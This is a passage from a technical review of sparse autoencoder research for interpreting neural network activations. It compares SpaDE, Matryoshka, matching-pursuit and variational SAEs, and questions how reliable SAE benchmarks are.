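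The set of allowed codes determines the shape of the region where a feature fires. With a ReLU or JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network stores three categories at points 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A flat boundary can separate the first or the last category from the others, but no single feature can fire only on the middle one. With TopK, a feature fires if its reading is among the k largest. This depends mainly on the direction of the activation, so the three categories are hard to tell apart. TopK also uses the same number of atoms for simple and complicated concepts.

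Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both problems. It works with distances instead of directions:

1. Each feature has a prototype, a learned point in activation space. The encoder computes the squared distance from the input to every prototype.
2. It multiplies these distances by a negative constant, so that closer prototypes get higher scores.
3. It finds the code nearest to these scores among all codes whose values are non-negative and sum to 1.

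With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and a constant of −1, an input of 2 gives the code (0, 1, 0), and an input of 2.2 gives (0, 0.8, 0.2). The middle category now has its own feature, and the number of active features can vary between inputs.

The team first tested these ideas on artificial clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU features detected a cluster perfectly when a flat boundary could isolate it, but had an F1 score of at most 0.5 when none could. SpaDE scored 1 in both cases. In another test, five clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded its number of dimensions, while the other SAEs used more atoms for clusters with more dimensions.

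SpaDE also did best on real activations. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best features identified parts of speech perfectly. In the image model DINOv2, its best features perfectly identified some of the ten image classes, including French horns and petrol pumps.

These experiments show that an encoder's assumptions affect which concepts it can find, but the concepts tested favour SpaDE. Clusters, parts of speech and image classes are mutually exclusive categories that tend to occupy separate regions of the space, as SpaDE assumes. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on mutually exclusive concepts. SpaDE's code sums to 1, so it seems less suitable for concepts like "French" and "legal", which can both be fully present in one text. SpaDE can also split a category into several overly specialised features.

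SpaDE's assumptions are only partly a prior. Its training penalty multiplies each coefficient by the squared distance between the input and that feature's prototype, so it depends on the data as well as the code. In a probability model, part of the penalty would belong to the likelihood.

### Why single directions cut up a circle

Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. If the seven points are equally spaced, Wednesday has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with Tuesday and −0.90 with Saturday. Representing the concept takes two dimensions, and the days lie around the circle in order.

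We can compare two dictionaries for this circle, assuming that every activation has length one and coefficients can't be negative:

- Four atoms, pointing in the positive and negative directions of two axes, with one axis running through Wednesday. The average L1 norm is 1.27.
- Seven atoms, one for each day. Every day needs a single coefficient of 1, so the average is 1.

Both dictionaries reconstruct the days perfectly, so the L1 penalty selects the one with seven atoms. The codes no longer show that Tuesday is closer to Wednesday than Saturday is, because no two days share an active atom. We can still recover the order by comparing the atoms, but only if we know which seven belong together.

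Lubana and colleagues prove a more general result about concepts that vary along a curve or a curved surface. If the number of active atoms is no greater than the number of dimensions along which the concept varies, an SAE with low reconstruction error must use different sets of atoms even for some inputs that are very close together. On a circle, for example, a single atom can reconstruct only the points along its own direction, so the SAE has to keep switching atoms around the circle.

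For days of the week, this mismatch arguably makes the features easier to name. Most people would find a "Wednesday" feature clearer than one for a horizontal axis on which Wednesday and Saturday are far apart. But if a network represented the time of day as a circle, the circle would have no natural dividing points. Seven atoms would each cover about three and a half hours, and another training run might put the boundaries elsewhere. So a prior can be wrong about the geometry and still yield nameable features, as long as people divide the concept in the same places as the atoms do.

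### Broad and narrow concepts

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, discourage feature absorption by training several nested dictionaries. If the sizes are 2,048 and 6,144, the first 2,048 atoms have to reconstruct the activation on their own, and so do the first 6,144. The loss adds the squared errors for all sizes.

The earlier dog example shows why this helps. Absorption lowered the average L1 norm from 0.120 to 0.108. Suppose the first atom, "dog", must now also reconstruct every input by itself. With separate atoms, it fires on labradors and misses only what is specific to them, which gives an average squared error of 0.02. After absorption, it doesn't fire on labradors, and the error is 0.04. Absorption lowers the penalty by 0.012λ but raises the error by 0.02, so separate atoms have the lower loss unless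 λ is above about 1.7. That would be a very strong penalty, since λ = 2 would completely suppress a factor of strength 1.

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 atoms on Gemma-2-2B. They compared them with BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active atoms across a batch of inputs. With an average of 40 active atoms per token, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
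|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Automated interpretability | Comparable | Comparable |

Absorption fell by about 90%, but automated interpretability scores hardly changed. An absorbed feature can still look clear, which makes this less surprising. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE had a feature for female words that stopped firing on "Lily" once the name had its own feature. The Matryoshka SAE had a feature for female names that also fired on "Lily", so its label is more reliable, even if the score doesn't improve.

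Bussmann and colleagues also report large gains on two of the SAEBench tests described earlier: spurious correlation removal, which uses gender and professions, and targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether removing one concept's features leaves others intact. But Chanin (2026) concludes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that nobody should use these two tests to evaluate SAEs. Chanin measured how much scores varied when the same SAE was tested with different seeds, how well they matched the truth on synthetic data, and whether they could distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Both tests failed more than one of these checks. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing, but even that separated variants of the same design poorly. The reduction in absorption is better evidence for Matryoshka SAEs because it doesn't depend on either of the rejected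 tests.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. Nested training can also distort the narrower features. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) found this in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, in an experiment with 20 synthetic concepts where three broad concepts each had three narrower ones. In the runs where the Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption, atoms for narrower concepts under the same broad concept pointed partly away from one another, although the true directions did not. This is probably because the broad atom can reconstruct more on its own if it includes a little of each narrower concept. The narrower atoms then have to subtract the parts that don't apply.

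Costa and colleagues changed the encoder instead. Their MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm. It finds the atom with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that atom multiplied by the dot product, and repeats this on the remainder. In the red, green and blue example, when red and green were present together, a one-pass readout returned each at half strength. Matching pursuit also starts with 0.5 of red, but then adds 0.75 of green, 0.375 of red and 0.19 of green. After these four steps the totals are 0.875 for red and 0.94 for green, and further steps bring both closer to the correct value of 1.

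This procedure suits hierarchies because the remainder is always perpendicular to the atom just subtracted. Once the encoder has removed "dog" from a labrador's activation, the next atom only has to represent what distinguishes labradors from other dogs. In the synthetic experiment, the MP-SAE recovered the true atoms and codes when narrower concepts of the same kind had a correlation of 0 or 0.3, but only partially at 0.6 and poorly at 0.9. The ordinary SAEs showed absorption throughout.

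However, the comparison also varied the sparsity limit. The other SAEs had to match the true average of 1.36 active concepts per input, while the MP-SAE could keep adding atoms until almost nothing remained to reconstruct. Since absorption lets an SAE use fewer active atoms, removing the limit may explain some of the improvement.

On four image models, MP-SAEs also reconstructed activations better than other SAEs with the same number of active atoms. In CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space, standard SAE features mostly responded to either images or captions, while many MP-SAE features responded to both. A single feature for pictures of dogs and the word "dog" would be closer to a human concept than a separate feature for each. Costa and colleagues report only preliminary results for language models, and they don't claim that the MP-SAE is better for all purposes.

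Better reconstruction can even accompany worse feature recovery. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features and varying amounts of interference from superposition. As interference increased, MP-SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. Their more flexible encoder apparently fit the interference. On a real language model, where nobody knows the true features, the higher variance explained would have looked like an improvement.

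### Modelling uncertainty

An SAE gives each coefficient a single value, even if a range of values would fit the data. A variational autoencoder (VAE) gives each coefficient a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then passes a random draw from that distribution to the decoder. VAE training maximises a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, so it accounts for the spread of possible codes that SAE training ignores.

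VAEs usually have a Gaussian prior, which favours dense codes when we look for the single most probable one. Uncertainty changes this. The penalty for each coefficient is

(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) / 2

This penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, so an unneeded coefficient adds nothing if it is pure noise. A precise coefficient with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 adds about 2.31. Of this, 1.81 comes from the small σ and would be the same for any μ. Each useful coefficient therefore adds a roughly fixed amount, much as it would under an L0 penalty.

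Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, combined a VAE with an SAE but fixed σ at 1. This removes the penalty on precision and leaves only μ²/2, the ordinary Gaussian penalty. As expected, that penalty alone didn't make the codes sparse, so they had to add TopK. On Pythia-70M, the combined model generally reconstructed activations slightly less well than a standard TopK SAE, and far more of its features never fired. Baker and Li inspected the features and found no large difference in interpretability. The combined model did better on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, the two tests that Chanin rejects.

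This null result is weak evidence against the prediction, because the new prior wasn't better. A Gaussian describes rare factors less accurately than a Laplace distribution does, and a distribution with a spike at zero describes them better still.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, let σ vary. They point out that the decoder in an ordinary VAE can't distinguish coefficients that contain information about a particular input from those that are noise, so it tends to use the same coefficients for every input and ignore the rest. Their model, VAEase, multiplies each random draw by 1 − σ before decoding. A coefficient that is pure noise has σ = 1 and becomes zero, while a precise one passes through almost unchanged. The decoder can then use different coefficients for different inputs.

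VAEase estimated the complexity of synthetic data more accurately than SAEs did. When the data came from three separate four-dimensional subspaces, it used 5, 4 and 4 coefficients, compared with 10, 11 and 8 for an L1-trained SAE. It was also both sparser and more accurate on activations from a Pythia model:

| Model | Average active coefficients | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 87.9 | 48.0 |
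| L1-trained SAE | 38.2 | 46.2 |
| TopK SAE | 30.0 | 45.1 |
| VAEase | 22.5 | 39.5 |

Lu and colleagues did not examine what the features meant, and they say that explaining language models was well outside the scope of their work. Their results would be a good reason to expect more interpretable features if sparsity and accuracy were enough to make features interpretable. But using the right number of coefficients for a subspace doesn't show that each one corresponds to a real factor, because many sets of axes span the same subspace.

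Other researchers have used a prior with a spike at zero. *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (2025) describes Variational Sparse Coding, a 2019 model whose encoder also estimates the probability that each coefficient is active. It attributes the model's interpretability to activating only a few coefficients per input, which assumes the link between sparsity and interpretability that we are trying to test. VICE, the earlier model with a spike-and-slab prior, found somewhat more reproducible dimensions on some datasets, but its developers didn't test whether people found them easier to understand. So far, modelling uncertainty has made codes sparser or more stable, but it has not been shown to make them more interpretable.

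### Did the priors already contain the concepts?

Finding a structure is weak evidence for a prior that imposes that structure. Temporal Feature Analysis would produce smooth codes from almost any text, but its design doesn't specify where the events in a story begin or how a random graph is arranged, so recovering those is a real finding. The Matryoshka loss favours broad features but contains nothing specific to letters, so its lower absorption for first letters is also a real finding. The evidence for SpaDE is the weakest, because it assumes separate clusters and the experiments scored it on separate clusters. Testing it on overlapping concepts would be more informative.

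This evidence partly supports the prediction. Better assumptions about hierarchy and time helped SAEs represent concepts that standard ones had broken up or missed. Reconstruction quality did not reliably reflect these improvements. It got slightly worse with Matryoshka training and stayed the same with Temporal Feature Analysis, while MP-SAEs reconstructed noisy synthetic data better as they recovered fewer of its features.

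The effect on interpretability is harder to judge because the usual scores rate one feature at a time. Much of what the better priors recovered lies in the relations between codes, such as which tokens belong to the same event. A feature's score would not improve if its code also showed that Tuesday comes before Wednesday. Researchers could test this with people, for example by asking them to find the boundaries in a story using only the codes. Bussmann and colleagues leave human evaluation of their features to future work.
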